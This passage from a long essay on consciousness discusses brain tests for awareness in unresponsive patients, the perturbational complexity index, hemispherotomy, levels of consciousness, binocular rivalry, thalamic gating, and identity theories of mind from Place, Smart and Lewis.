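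The case became stronger in 2010, when Owen, Martin Monti and colleagues reported that five of 54 vegetative and minimally conscious patients could produce such patterns on request. They asked one of the five to imagine tennis for "yes" and moving around a familiar place for "no". He correctly answered five of six questions about his life, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. An automatic reaction to a word could hardly have produced this, because he had to use the same image to answer different questions correctly.

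In by far the largest study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 353 patients at six centres, using brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in their brain activity, which doctors call *cognitive motor dissociation*. Of the 112 who visibly followed commands, only 43 (38 per cent) passed the same kind of test. Most patients known to be able to follow commands therefore failed, so failing the test is weak evidence that someone is unconscious. A patient might fail because they are deaf, fall asleep, don't understand the language or forget the task after a few seconds.

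These tests establish creature consciousness by detecting one specific conscious content. A patient who imagines tennis when asked to is conscious, but a patient who cannot form an image on request might still feel pain or hear voices. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes a less demanding test, in which patients only have to listen to series of sounds. The brain can register an odd sound within a short series without awareness, but registering a break in a pattern that extends over many series is closely associated with awareness. The doctor still infers that the patient is conscious from a response to one particular stimulus.

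### An echo in the cortex

The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) avoids the problem, because the patient does not have to hear, understand or imagine anything. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and an EEG records how the activity spreads. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation:

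1. Record the electrical response for about 300 milliseconds after the pulse.
2. Estimate where in the cortex the activity arose, and make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the response is statistically significant and 0 elsewhere.
3. Compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which counts how many distinct pieces it needs to build up a string of digits. A string of 16 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only three pieces: a 0, a 1, and a remainder that copies what came before. The irregular string 0001101001000101 needs six.
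4. Correct the count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s in it.

If *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of entries and *p* the proportion of 1s, then

PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A large random table scores about 1. The score is low if areas of the cortex have stopped communicating, because the response dies out near the coil. It is also low if the areas all react in the same way, because the response spreads widely but is uniform. A high score requires areas that affect one another but respond differently.

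In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.31 using 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included waking, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and the unconscious ones included dreamless sleep and propofol anaesthesia. The cut-off separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones perfectly, but they had chosen it to fit this sample, so its performance on new patients is more informative. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it. So did 9 of 43 vegetative patients, and these 9 may have been conscious without being able to show it. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reported similar results in a separate group, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones scoring above the cut-off.

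*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* helps to explain the low scores. Unresponsive patients scored between 0.13 and 0.30, while healthy, awake people scored between 0.32 and 0.64. After the pulse, the patients' cortical cells tended to fall silent for a moment, as they do in deep sleep. The complexity of the response grew for about 272 milliseconds in the healthy people but levelled off after about 197 in the patients. The earlier the silence came, the earlier the complexity stopped growing. The patients' cortex still reacted to the pulse, but the silence seems to have cut short the exchange between its areas.

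The index has limits. The two groups' scores come very close together at the cut-off, so a small measurement error could move a patient across it. Nobody can check independently whether an unresponsive patient with a high score is conscious. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) complain in *Methodological issues in consciousness research* that the field has no agreed way of measuring consciousness. The problem applies to PCI too, because its cut-off is based on what people report. A cut-off that works for human adults may not work for babies or octopuses. The results also do not confirm integrated information theory, which inspired the index and roughly identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to bind information into a unified whole. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* points out that the theory goes far beyond what the index measures.

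People in dreamless sleep score low on PCI although they keep the capacity for consciousness, so PCI tracks whether the brain is in a condition to support experience at the time of the test. Doctors cannot learn from it what the experience is like.

### Cortex cut off from everything else

If a working cortex were enough for consciousness, a cortex that lost its connections but kept its blood supply should still have experiences. Surgeons create something close to this situation when they treat severe epilepsy in children with a *hemispherotomy*. They disconnect a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in place. The other hemisphere keeps the child awake and able to talk. The disconnected cortex receives almost no signals from the senses and cannot move anything, so it could not report an experience even if it had one.

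Early evidence suggested that a surgically isolated hemisphere might remain conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found that areas of the isolated hemisphere still worked together in the usual networks. A computer program grouped the patterns with those of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report that even the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves, persists after the operation. However, such networks also persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, and Bauer and colleagues regard the activity as necessary for consciousness but not proof of it.

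Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded the electrical activity directly. They compared EEGs from ten awake children before the operation and an average of 20 months after it. Surgeons had disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The main measure was the *spectral exponent*, which describes how steeply the signal's power falls as frequency rises. If the exponent is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if it is −3, to an eighth. The more negative the exponent, the more slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep.

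The exponent of the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children. It now lay between the values for the second and third stages of sleep in 44 healthy children, while the connected side stayed close to their waking values. The change did not seem to depend on the cause of the epilepsy or the extent of the surgery. The pattern differed from ordinary sleep in that the slow waves were smaller and there were no spindles, which are brief bursts that depend on the thalamus.

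This is good evidence that living cortex with its networks largely intact does not keep itself awake, but weaker evidence that the isolated cortex has no experiences. Marcello Massimini, the senior author, told Scientific American, in *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, that slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness. They also occur during some psychedelic experiences and in people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, who are plainly conscious. The operation also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem, the thalamus, the senses and the other hemisphere, so we can't tell from the recordings which loss mattered, or whether the missing part would have made consciousness possible or supplied some of its content.

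They do fit Bayne's remark about stimulating the face area in a bottle. The isolated hemisphere still has its specialised areas, but it seems to lack the condition in which their activity could affect anyone's experience.

### Is there a scale of consciousness?

In *Are there levels of consciousness?* (2016), Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Owen argue against ranking these conditions on a scale from coma, through the vegetative and minimally conscious states, to ordinary waking. Their first reason is conceptual. Either there is something it is like to be a patient or there isn't, so one patient cannot have more of this property than another. As Hohwy says in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, "You're always either conscious or not conscious". Their second reason is that global states differ in several ways at once, including which contents a person can experience and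 what the person can do with them, such as reason about them, remember them or act on them. One state can therefore rank above another in some respects and below it in others. Bayne and Olivia Carter later gave the example of psychedelic drugs, which can make perception more vivid while impairing attention and abstract thought.

McKilliam considers what else a "level" could be and finds a problem with each suggestion. It cannot be wakefulness, because dreamers are conscious and vegetative patients go through periods of waking. If it were the vividness of a person's clearest experience, a vegetative patient with one intense pain would be as conscious as an alert adult. The range of contents that a person *could* experience is a more promising suggestion, but it leaves out the ability to direct attention and the ability to act on what one experiences. A doctor who restored the whole range without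 restoring either ability would not have cured the patient.

Two examples support McKilliam's claim that a global state is not itself an experience. Snorkelling over a coral reef feels very different from queuing in a government office, but a person is in the same global state, being awake, during both. In a false awakening, a person dreams of waking up, and the dream may feel just like really waking up although the global state is different. Being awake consists in having certain capacities available, such as the ability to recognise a face, whether or not there is a face to see. These capacities are not themselves experiences, since a person can be able to feel pain without being in pain.

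On this account, global states still have a partial order. If a person can do everything in one state that they can do in another, and more, it makes sense to rank the first state higher. If each state allows something the other doesn't, there may be no fact about which is higher.

Fortier-Davy and Millière, in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, broadly agree with the criticism of levels but raise a dilemma for it. Suppose that Alice is richer and taller than Bob and has higher blood pressure. Alice is not ahead of Bob in any overall respect. If the dimensions of consciousness are as unrelated as these, then even a state that scored highest on every dimension would not be a higher state of consciousness. But if they are more like happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning, which all contribute to well-being, then it should be possible to combine the scores into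 a single degree of consciousness.

The second half of the dilemma is too strong. Alice might be better off than Bob because she is ahead in happiness, health and meaning, even if no one could say how much happiness makes up for a given loss of meaning. A partial order needs only comparisons like this one, where one person is ahead on every dimension. Fortier-Davy and Millière raise a stronger objection when they ask how researchers should count the dimensions. Someone could add a sense of reality to the list, or divide attention in two, and neither Bayne and Carter nor McKilliam has a rule for deciding when the list is complete.

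A single number can be a useful sign of something that varies in many ways, as body temperature is of illness. Consciousness could therefore vary in many ways even though some findings appear to favour a single scale. *Hierarchical fluctuation shapes a dynamic flow linked to states of consciousness* describes one pattern of variability in the cortex that shifts along a continuum across sleep, anaesthesia, drowsiness and psychedelic states. This variability measure is also unusually high in people with psychiatric disorders, and it would be odd to conclude that they are more conscious than everyone else. PCI is a single number too, and according to *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, it remains to be seen how the multidimensional view will fit with measures like these. A PCI of 0.6 does not show that someone is twice as conscious as a person who scores 0.3. The evidence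 supports using PCI to separate people who have experiences from people who have none, which is compatible with everything Bayne, Hohwy and Owen say.

### Separating the state from its contents

Experimenters can change what a person experiences without changing their global state. A volunteer who misses a masked picture stays awake throughout. Anaesthetists change the global state, whatever the patient was thinking about. PCI provides a way to tell whether someone is conscious without knowing anything they are conscious of. Science can therefore make progress on which brains are conscious as well as on the contents of experience, though no laboratory results explain why a complex response to a magnetic pulse should go with any experience at all.

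The two kinds of explanation are harder to separate in theory. McKilliam defines a global state partly by the range and quality of the contents it makes available, so a full explanation of how waking differs from sedation would have to explain why a waking person can see a face as a face while a sedated one may get only fragments. Some meditators and sleepers report awareness with no content. If they are right, a person can be in a global state without experiencing any of the contents it makes available, but the state would still be defined partly by which contents were available. Explanations of particular contents, in turn, usually assume a working brainstem and thalamus, and a cortex that is not in the condition of the children's disconnected hemispheres.

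A family at the bedside finds it hard to separate whether a patient is conscious from what she is conscious of. Hohwy suggests asking the second question, for instance, whether she hears her relatives' voices or only unintelligible noise. A high PCI could give the family reason to think she is conscious, but not that she can hear them.

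## Two images, one percept: what decides what a person sees

What a person sees can keep changing while she stays awake and looks at the same thing. This happens in *binocular rivalry*, when each eye receives a different image. Suppose a device with mirrors shows her left eye stripes that tilt to the left and her right eye stripes that tilt to the right. She usually sees one set of stripes for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a crisscross of both, and the two alternate for as long as she looks. Psychologists call what she sees at a given moment her *percept*. Because the percept changes while the images and her global state stay the same, experimenters can look for brain activity that changes with it.

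Charles Wheatstone, who invented the stereoscope, described rivalry between patterns in 1838. He showed each eye a different letter and found that one letter dominated for a while, broke into fragments mixed with pieces of the other, and then gave way to it. Logothetis (1998) reviews later psychological findings in *Single units and conscious vision*. The alternation is irregular, and people can learn to influence its speed but cannot keep one image in view for as long as they like. The brain keeps processing the image that has disappeared. Staring at tilted lines makes vertical lines look tilted the other way afterwards, and this after-effect is just as strong if rivalry hides the tilted lines for part of the time.

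In at least some conditions, the competition is between the brain's representations of the two images, not between the eyes. Logothetis and his colleagues tested this by swapping the two sets of stripes between people's eyes every third of a second. People saw one tilt for about two seconds on average, during which the stripes changed eyes about six times. If the brain had been shutting out one eye at a time, they would have seen the tilt change three times a second.

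### Recording from monkeys

Much of the evidence comes from monkeys, because experimenters can rarely record from single cells in a person's visual cortex. *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (Leopold and Logothetis, 1996) describes two monkeys that had learned to press levers to report which way stripes tilted. The experimenters had several reasons to trust the reports. When they gradually replaced one of the rival images so that both eyes saw the same stripes, the monkeys responded correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. During rivalry, the monkeys' percepts lasted longer on average than people's but varied in the same irregular way. Raising the contrast of one image shortened the periods for which it was hidden, as it does in people.

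The experimenters then studied 101 cells, one at a time. Many cells in the visual cortex fire most for stripes of a particular tilt. During rivalry, the experimenters showed one eye stripes at the cell's preferred tilt and the other eye stripes at right angles to them. A cell that responds only to what reaches the eyes should fire at a steady rate, whereas a cell that follows the percept should fire faster or slower as the monkey's reports change.

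Logothetis had already tested cells in an area that responds to motion, using moving patterns. He and David Sheinberg later tested cells in the temporal lobe, which respond to whole objects such as faces. In that experiment the monkeys pulled one lever when they saw a sunburst pattern and another when they saw a face, an animal or some other object. They also learned to pull neither lever for a mixture, so that their reports would cover only the moments when one picture was fully visible. The share of cells that followed the percept rose steeply from the first visual areas to the temporal lobe:

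| Area | What its cells mainly respond to | Cells that changed with the percept |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2, the first areas of the visual cortex | Edges, tilt | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4 | Shape, colour | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT | Motion | 43% |
| Temporal lobe | Whole objects, faces | About 90% |

Unexpectedly, six of the 26 V4 cells whose activity changed fired most when their preferred tilt was hidden. Logothetis suggests that such cells help suppress the losing image. No cell in the temporal lobe fired only while its preferred picture was hidden. He therefore suggested that the competition is already over by the time signals reach the temporal lobe, and that activity there might be the correlate of conscious perception.

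He adds that nobody yet knew whether this activity was necessary or sufficient for seeing the picture. Finding out would require switching the cells on or off and observing what the monkey then reports. The location of the competition is also less certain than the table suggests. According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, blood-flow scans in people show signals that follow the percept even in V1, and researchers still disagree about where the alternation happens.

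### A contest between two theories

Rivalry experiments identify cells whose activity changes with the percept, but a theory has to explain why that activity should be conscious. Two of the best-known theories emphasize opposite ends of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this broadcast. Supporters of integrated information theory locate consciousness mainly in a zone towards the back of the cortex.

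The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of both theories and neutral researchers to compare the two. Before collecting the data, its members agreed on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They measured blood flow in 120 of the participants and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

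The first prediction was about where the brain carries information about what a person sees. A computer program used electrode recordings to identify whether someone was looking at a face or an object. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time with recordings from the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent of the time with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The program could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from the prefrontal recordings. This was a difficulty for the workspace theory, because people who see a face also see which way it is turned.

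The second prediction was about the timing of brain activity. The workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will produce one burst of activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both bursts at the predicted times. Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back of the cortex that lasts as long as the picture does, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there recorded it.

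Integrated information theory did worse on the third prediction, that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while the person looked at the picture. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony. The workspace theory predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects. The measure chosen in advance did not show this link in the electrode recordings, but another measure did.

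The consortium did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an assessment of the experiment, points out that insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Either side could still keep its central idea by revising its claim about where in the brain the process occurs. Ferrante and colleagues accept this, because they tested the theories' claims about the brain but could not directly test the mathematics of integrated information or the idea of a workspace.

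The experiment bears on which brain activity goes with which content, and for how long. Everyone was awake and could see the pictures, so the experiment did not compare a conscious person with an unconscious one, or a picture that someone saw with one that she missed. This limits what the first result can show. During rivalry, most cells in V1 keep responding to stripes that the monkey does not see, so a computer program could probably work out the tilt of the unseen stripes from that activity. Being able to read a face's orientation from activity in some part of the cortex is therefore weak evidence that this activity makes the orientation conscious.

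### The face area in a bottle

Temporal-lobe activity may explain why a monkey sees a face rather than a sunburst, but the monkey is conscious in either case. The same activity in Bayne's bottled face area would presumably produce no experience, so it determines which experience occurs only in a brain that is already doing whatever else consciousness requires. If the neural correlate of seeing a face has to be sufficient for that experience, a rivalry experiment finds only the part of the correlate that changes when the percept changes.

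Even in a conscious person, activity in the relevant brain area may not be enough for them to see an object. After damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, some people can see an object on their left when it is alone but miss it when another object appears on their right. Neurologists call this *extinction*. Geraint Rees and others scanned such patients and found that the visual cortex still responded to the missed object in the way it normally responds to objects of that kind. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that the patients might experience the object without being able to report it. If they do not experience it, its representation in the cortex lacks something that the representation of the object they saw has.

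When the percept switches during rivalry, the person's experience represents a different tilt and also feels different. The activity of cells that follow the percept might therefore correlate with the experience's representational content, its phenomenal character or both, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

### Building blocks or a single field

What the bottled face area lacks depends on how consciousness is structured. In 2000, the philosopher John Searle distinguished two models. On the *building-block* model, a person's overall experience consists of smaller units, such as the sight of a tomato and the sound of middle C, each of which is conscious in its own right. On the *unified-field* model, there is one conscious field, and seeing the tomato and hearing the note are changes in it. Searle favoured the unified-field model and concluded that looking for the neural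 correlate of vision was a mistake, because "there is no such thing as a separate visual consciousness".

Bayne makes the contrast more precise by comparing everything in the brain that is needed to see the tomato with everything that is needed to hear the note. The two sets have no part in common on the building-block model, but on the field model they share the activity that sustains the field. This version does not imply that research on vision is a mistake, because each experience also has its own part for researchers to find.

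Some researchers come close to the building-block model. Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki hold that activity at each stage of visual processing produces its own "micro-consciousness", and that the brain joins these together. Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie think that a person has several consciousnesses at once, at least one for each sense. Bayne counts integrated information theory as a field model, and thinks the workspace theory could arguably count as one too. If so, the Cogitate experiment compared two versions of the field model, and we cannot use it to judge whether the building-block model is right.

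Bayne's first argument for the field is that experiences are unified. Someone who hears a chainsaw while reading has a single experience that includes both the noise and the page. We would expect this if one mechanism makes them both conscious. A defender of building blocks needs a further process to join them, and such processes sometimes break down. Some patients should then have "orphaned" experiences that are not part of anything larger, but Bayne knows of none. People with one form of agnosia can no longer see the parts of a cup as a cup, but they still experience the parts at the same time.

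A more troubling case is that of patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. If an experimenter flashes the word "key-ring" so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left, the patient says that she saw "ring", while her left hand picks out a picture of a key. Many researchers conclude that she has two streams of consciousness. Bayne thinks she more likely has a single stream that switches between the hemispheres. He adds that even two streams would not help the building-block model much, because a stream that takes up a whole hemisphere is far too large to be one of the model's building blocks.

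The absence of known orphaned experiences is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patient could hardly report an experience cut off from all the others, including those that guide speech. Doctors would have to infer it from odd behaviour, as they do in split-brain patients, and an isolated experience of a sound or a colour might not affect behaviour at all.

The second argument is that people usually lose and regain consciousness as a whole. Someone waking from dreamless sleep does not get her sight back first, then her hearing, then her feelings. Bayne makes a similar point about global states. A person does not normally start dreaming in one sense while staying awake in the others, and hypnosis affects her experience generally. He allows for possible exceptions, such as lucid dreams (in which people know they are dreaming), which may combine features of dreaming and waking.

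The best reply is that separate units can depend on the same supply. If the brainstem and thalamus provide something that all the units need, the units will start and stop together. A change in the supply could also alter them all at once, which would account for dreaming and hypnosis. Bayne accepts that this could be the explanation but finds it less simple, partly because the structures that regulate global states are so close to the ones that make consciousness possible. But one would also expect these structures to be close if they all belonged to the supply.

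Bayne also argues that contents compete to become conscious. A person may be absorbed by a faint sound in a quiet room but not notice it when she is in pain, so whether one content becomes conscious depends on how strong the others are. Rivalry is a poor example of this, because both images are visual and the competition might occur only within vision. Competition between a sound and a pain is harder to explain if hearing and bodily feeling are independent. A defender of building blocks can say that the blocks interact, so that one produces an experience only when the others are less active. Bayne replies that mechanisms so dependent on one another begin to look like parts of a single mechanism. This seems to me his strongest argument, although the competition could still arise in whatever activates the blocks, such as attention.

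### A loop through the thalamus

Bayne himself proposes that an experience depends on a loop between the cortex and the thalamus. The cortical part of the loop makes the experience one of a face or of a melody, and the thalamic part joins it to everything else the person is experiencing. Extinction suggests that the thalamus and the face area might both be active without the person seeing a face, because their activity also has to be integrated. The bottled face area has no thalamus to form a loop with.

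Bayne prefers the loop account to the view that a content becomes conscious by entering a global workspace. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex often plan badly but are clearly conscious. Some children born with almost no cortex also show signs of consciousness. These children are also a problem for the loop account if they lack the cortical half of the loop, although Bayne allows that structures below the cortex may contribute some contents, especially emotions and bodily sensations.

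*Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop* (Fang, Dang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presents evidence that activity in the thalamus differs between a flash that a person sees and an identical flash that she misses. If the thalamus only kept the cortex awake, its activity would not need to differ in this way. The participants were patients who already had thin electrodes deep in their brains as part of treatment for severe headaches, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*. An icon flashed on a screen, so faint that they noticed it only about half the time, and they reported whether they had seen it by how they moved their eyes. They could not prepare the eye movement in advance, which makes it less likely that the recordings merely reflected them preparing to answer.

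Fang and colleagues recorded from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time. When the patients noticed the icon, activity in two groups of thalamic cells, the intralaminar and medial nuclei, changed earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex or in another part of the thalamus. These nuclei and the prefrontal cortex also briefly synchronised, and slow rhythms in the nuclei appeared to lead. The researchers conclude that the nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

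Other recordings fit this result. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes an earlier study in which a thalamic signal also depended on whether seven patients with electrodes in their brains consciously perceived what they were shown. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports that cells in the thalamus also respond differently to touches that awake surgical patients detect and touches they miss. The thalamus therefore seems to be involved in individual perceptions, in touch as well as vision.

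There are reasons for caution. Scientific American reports that the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik thinks the task might have tracked attention to the icon rather than experience of it. Because the surgeons placed the electrodes where the patients needed them, the researchers may have missed other relevant areas, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*. The signal appeared in the thalamus before the prefrontal cortex, but this does not show that it appeared in the thalamus before the visual cortex, which lies at the other end of the brain.

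The patients were awake whether or not they noticed the icon, so the study is about whether a particular content becomes conscious, not what makes a person conscious at all or why the icon looks the way it does. But the intralaminar nuclei also help regulate wakefulness, so one structure may help determine both whether someone is conscious and which contents reach her consciousness. Bayne's loop would lead us to expect this, but the building-block model is also compatible with it, because a thalamic gate might enable each experience separately without being part of any of them. Evidence that the same thalamic activity accompanies experiences in all the senses would support the field model more strongly, though separate units could still share a gate.

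### Does the creature or the state come first?

The two models of consciousness suggest different orders of explanation. If separate conscious units make up a mind, explaining the units fully explains why the creature is conscious. If the units are modifications of a field, we have to explain the field as well. Philosophers also disagree about what being conscious consists in, a related dispute that no recording could settle by itself.

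In 1995 Block claimed that creature consciousness is "parasitic" on state consciousness. On his view, for there to be something it is like to be me is just for me to have at least one state that there is something it is like to be in. Barbieri (2023), in *Taking Phenomenology at Face Value*, calls this the priority of state consciousness and thinks that most current theories take it for granted. This assumption explains why philosophers mostly ask what makes a *state* conscious and expect the answer to explain what makes a creature conscious too.

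Block's claim concerns what being conscious consists in, so it is compatible with Bayne's field, which concerns how the brain brings consciousness about. A shirt is coloured because it is red, or some other particular colour, even if the factory fixes every dye by the same process. In the same way, a woman might count as conscious because she is seeing stripes, even if the mechanism that makes this experience conscious also serves all her others.

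Barbieri's objection is aimed at philosophers who combine Block's claim with an emphasis on subjective character, the fact that an experience is *for* someone. Suppose that the woman is seeing left-tilted stripes. These philosophers are committed to three claims:

1. She is conscious because she is in a conscious state.
2. Her state is conscious because it is for her.
3. It is for her because she is consciously aware of it.

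The awareness in the third claim belongs to the woman, so it is a form of creature consciousness. The first claim explains her consciousness by the consciousness of her mental state, and the other two reverse this explanation. Barbieri concludes that anyone who accepts the second and third claims has to give up the first.

One reply is that being conscious *of* something is different from simply being conscious, so the explanation is not circular. Barbieri answers that nobody can experience something without being an experiencer. Besides, Block's claim is meant to cover every kind of creature consciousness, including consciousness of one's own states.

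Another reply is that the experience is aware of itself, so the explanation doesn't need the woman's awareness. Dan Zahavi and Kenneth Williford hold views of this kind, which go back to Jean-Paul Sartre. Barbieri objects that it is people, not mental states, who are aware of things. One can avoid the objection by saying that the subject *is* the experience, but then the creature and the state are the same thing, and the claim that one comes before the other becomes trivial.

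Kriegel's theory offers a more promising solution because it explains the woman's awareness by something that is not itself conscious. Her state represents itself, which makes her aware of it, and her awareness makes the state conscious. Barbieri replies that self-representation is not a form of state consciousness, so Kriegel still explains a kind of creature consciousness without appealing to a conscious state, and Block's claim rules that out. Barbieri is correct, but this is a minor problem for Kriegel's theory. The explanation starts from representation and is not circular, and Kriegel could drop Block's claim while keeping almost everything else.

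The third claim is the easiest to doubt. Higher-order theorists accept that a person must be aware of a state for it to be conscious, but say this awareness is usually unconscious. If they are right, this awareness is not the sort of consciousness that Block was trying to explain, and there is no circle. Barbieri replies on behalf of the opposing philosophers that subjective character is part of how an experience feels, so the awareness behind it must be felt too. But if the woman's awareness of her experience is itself an experience, it seems she would have to be aware of that as well, and so on without end, unless an awareness can somehow include itself.

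Barbieri acknowledges that someone who is sure that states come first can reverse the argument and use it as a reason to deny that experiences are conscious by being for a subject. Those who keep the second and third claims must explain how a creature becomes aware of its own states. Rivalry experiments offer little help with this, because the monkey at the levers is already aware of what it sees.

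## Pain and C-fibres: is a kind of experience a kind of brain state?

Experiments on rivalry and the thalamus can show that an experience and some brain activity occur together. Type identity is the stronger claim that a kind of experience is a kind of brain activity. Philosophers' usual example is "Pain is the firing of C-fibres".

The claim that pain is C-fibre firing is wrong as physiology. C-fibres are thin, slow nerve fibres that run from the skin and internal organs to the spinal cord, so their firing isn't a brain state. Some of them respond to warmth or to things that cause itching, and different fibres carry the first sharp pain of a pinprick. C-fibres also keep firing when a surgeon cuts into an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. Philosophers use "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for whatever brain state pain might turn out to be. Kripke (1980) gives the best-known argument against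 the identity in *Naming and Necessity*. He admits to knowing "virtually nothing about C-fibers", but his argument is meant to work for any physical state proposed instead.

### Identities that science discovers

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that logic alone showed that experiences could not be brain processes. People can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, and there is no contradiction in saying that a man is in pain while nothing is happening in his skull. U. T. Place, a psychologist at Oxford, replied in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that these philosophers had confused two uses of the word "is". One gives a definition, as in "A square is an equilateral rectangle". The other states a fact that can only be learned by observation, as in "His table is an old packing case". Place thought that "Consciousness is a process in the brain" was a statement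 of the second kind, though it covered every case of consciousness and the other sentence was about a single table.

Place found a closer parallel in lightning. We say that lightning *is* a motion of electric charges, even though people cannot see the charges however carefully they look at a flash. Constant correlation is not enough to justify this claim, since the tides vary with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. According to Place, we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific set, together with the relevant theory, directly explains the everyday set. Charges moving through the air produce the kind of light that makes people report a flash. By the same standard, pain is a brain process if the brain process explains what people report when they are in pain.

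Some physiologists doubted that any brain process could do this. Place attributed their doubt to what he called the *phenomenological fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a screen inside them. On his account, a woman who reports a green after-image is only saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light. The experience itself does not have to be green, so her report does not require a green object outside the physical world, even though nothing in front of her or in her brain is green.

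Place had shown at most that the identity could be true. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, offered simplicity as a reason to believe it. A thing cannot be correlated with itself. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes. So if sensations are only *correlated* with brain processes, they are something extra, the one thing in the world that physics leaves out. They would also need their own laws to connect them to the brain. These laws would relate sensations to arrangements of billions of nerve cells, whereas the known basic laws of physics relate simple things such as particles. Smart could not believe in such laws, or in the sensations that would hang from them, which the philosopher Herbert Feigl had called "nomological danglers".

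Smart accepted that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and *epiphenomenalism*, the view that brains produce experiences which have no effects of their own. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that the earth was created about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but scientists ignore it because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. As Smart himself said, the comparison is fair only if there is no good argument that experiences and brain processes are two different things.

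The objection that worried Smart most was that even if pains are brain processes, they must have some special mental property by which people recognise them. He replied that reports of experience are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they really see an orange. The report leaves open whether that process is physical. Smart was not sure that the reply worked, because it requires people to notice that two of their states are alike without noticing in what way.

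### An argument from causes

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, thought that materialists did not need to appeal to simplicity, because their other beliefs already committed them to the identity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes something an experience of a certain kind is its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people wince and try to get away.
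2. Every physical event that has an explanation has a purely physical one, so nothing nonphysical is needed to explain why anyone winces.
3. If anything nonphysical exists, it therefore makes no difference to what happens physically, and it cannot have the causal role of pain.
4. So pain is a physical state. Nobody has any idea which physical states could have this role except states of the nervous system.

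Lewis compares pain to the unlocked state of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is, by definition, the state that results from setting the right combination and that lets the lock open when pulled. A person who takes the lock apart may find a row of slotted discs, and discover that setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. Having the slots lined up is therefore the same state as being unlocked. Lewis adds "for these locks" because another design might work differently, which leaves room for pain to be a different physical state in another species.

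The second premise is a hope about science that most materialists share. The first is more controversial, and Lewis did not claim to prove it. He recommended it as an improvement on behaviourism, the view that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Behaviourists have trouble with a perfect actor who spends his whole life pretending to be in pain, and with a paralysed person who is in pain but can never show it. Lewis can allow for both, because he defines pain by its *typical* causes and effects. But someone who thinks pain is essentially a feeling will reply that Lewis has identified the state that has those causes and effects without showing that this state is the feeling of pain.

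### Kripke's argument against identity

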